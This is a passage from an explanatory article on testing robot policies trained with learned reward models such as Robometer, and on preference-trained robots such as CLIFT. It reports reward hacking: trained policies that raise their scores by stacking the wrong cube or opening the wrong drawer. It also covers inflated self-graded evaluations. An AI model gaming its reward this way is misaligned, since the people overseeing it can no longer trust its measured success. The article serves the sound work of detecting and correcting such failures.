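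This gives testers a check to run before training. They run the initial policy, sort its failures by type, and see whether any type scores higher than the runs it would replace. Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three block arrangements would cause problems in a stacking task. In that arrangement, training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, while the rate did not rise in the other two. The check depends on people recognising the relevant types of failure, so it could miss one that the initial policy never produces.

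The last row of the table shows the results of their fix. They redrew each run with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earned any reward. Redrawing a scene is easy in a simulator but would be harder in a cluttered kitchen.

### Why a reward model should not grade its own policy

If a laboratory also uses its video-rating model for the final evaluation, the results can be misleading, as the last column of that table shows. By Robometer's scores, the policy trained on Robometer improved more than twice as much as the one trained on true completion, but it actually succeeded no more often and opened the wrong drawer far more often. Training had selected behaviour that Robometer scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake, so a high score afterwards partly measures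 how well the training exploited those mistakes.

Robometer also outputs a probability of success, which its developers use to decide when a run is over. In a related experiment on the drawer task, this detector flagged 73% of the successful runs and 89% of the wrong-drawer runs as successes. At those rates, if 100 runs included 27 successes and 25 wrong drawers, it would flag about 42 of those 52 runs as successes, plus any false alarms on other failures.

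A second reward model may make the same errors as the first. Robometer and RoboReward both build on versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and both were trained partly on data from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Both also rewarded the robot for opening the wrong drawer, so high scores from both would be only weak evidence that a run had succeeded.

A learned judge can still save work if people also score a random sample of the runs it scores. The tester can then correct the judge's average score by its average error on that sample, as SureSim does with a simulator. The sample has to come from the final policy, because the judge may have been much more accurate on earlier policies.

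People can also look first at the runs where the reward model is least reliable. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that reward models can give falsely high scores in unfamiliar situations. Their model estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current images with the start of the task and once by comparing them with the goal, and gives an estimate less weight when the two disagree. If one comparison put the mug robot's progress at 30% and the other at 90%, a person should watch that run. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since both come from the same network and may share its errors.

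### How recent preference-trained robots were tested

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had people compare robot runs on several qualities the people named themselves, such as speed or hygiene, instead of choosing the better run overall. An overall choice is hard when, for example, one run uses the spatula to serve toast but drops it, while another delivers the toast with the gripper's bare fingers. On four real tasks, with 20 rollouts per method, the resulting policies beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points.

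Part of that gain may come from having more labels, since each pair of videos yields several. When Torne and colleagues gave the ordinary method the same number of labels in a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, it succeeded in 79% of runs and theirs in 84%, a difference well within the margin of error. In another simulated task, their method kept a large advantage. Keeping the qualities separate also lets a tester ask new judges about each one and find out which part of the reward is wrong.

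Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, used preferences to improve Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device on a humanoid robot. One expert compared 100 pairs of runs. GPT-5.5 proposed 12 sets of step-by-step scores for each run, and the team kept those that best matched the expert's choices. They trained a reward model on these scores and then held it fixed. After two rounds of practice, success rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle into a cup carrier, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate from one hand to the other. Each figure is based on 100 runs.

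The team counted successes by fixed criteria for each task rather than by the reward model's scores, so these results avoid the circularity and are good evidence that the learned reward taught the robot something useful. But every round used the same five to ten starting layouts per task, and the runs used to measure one policy's success became training data for the next. The final policies were therefore tested on layouts already in their training data, so their success rates of 96% to 100% measure how reliably they repeat tasks from familiar layouts. To test generalisation, the team would need new layouts and objects, and new judgements from people other than the expert whose preferences shaped the reward.
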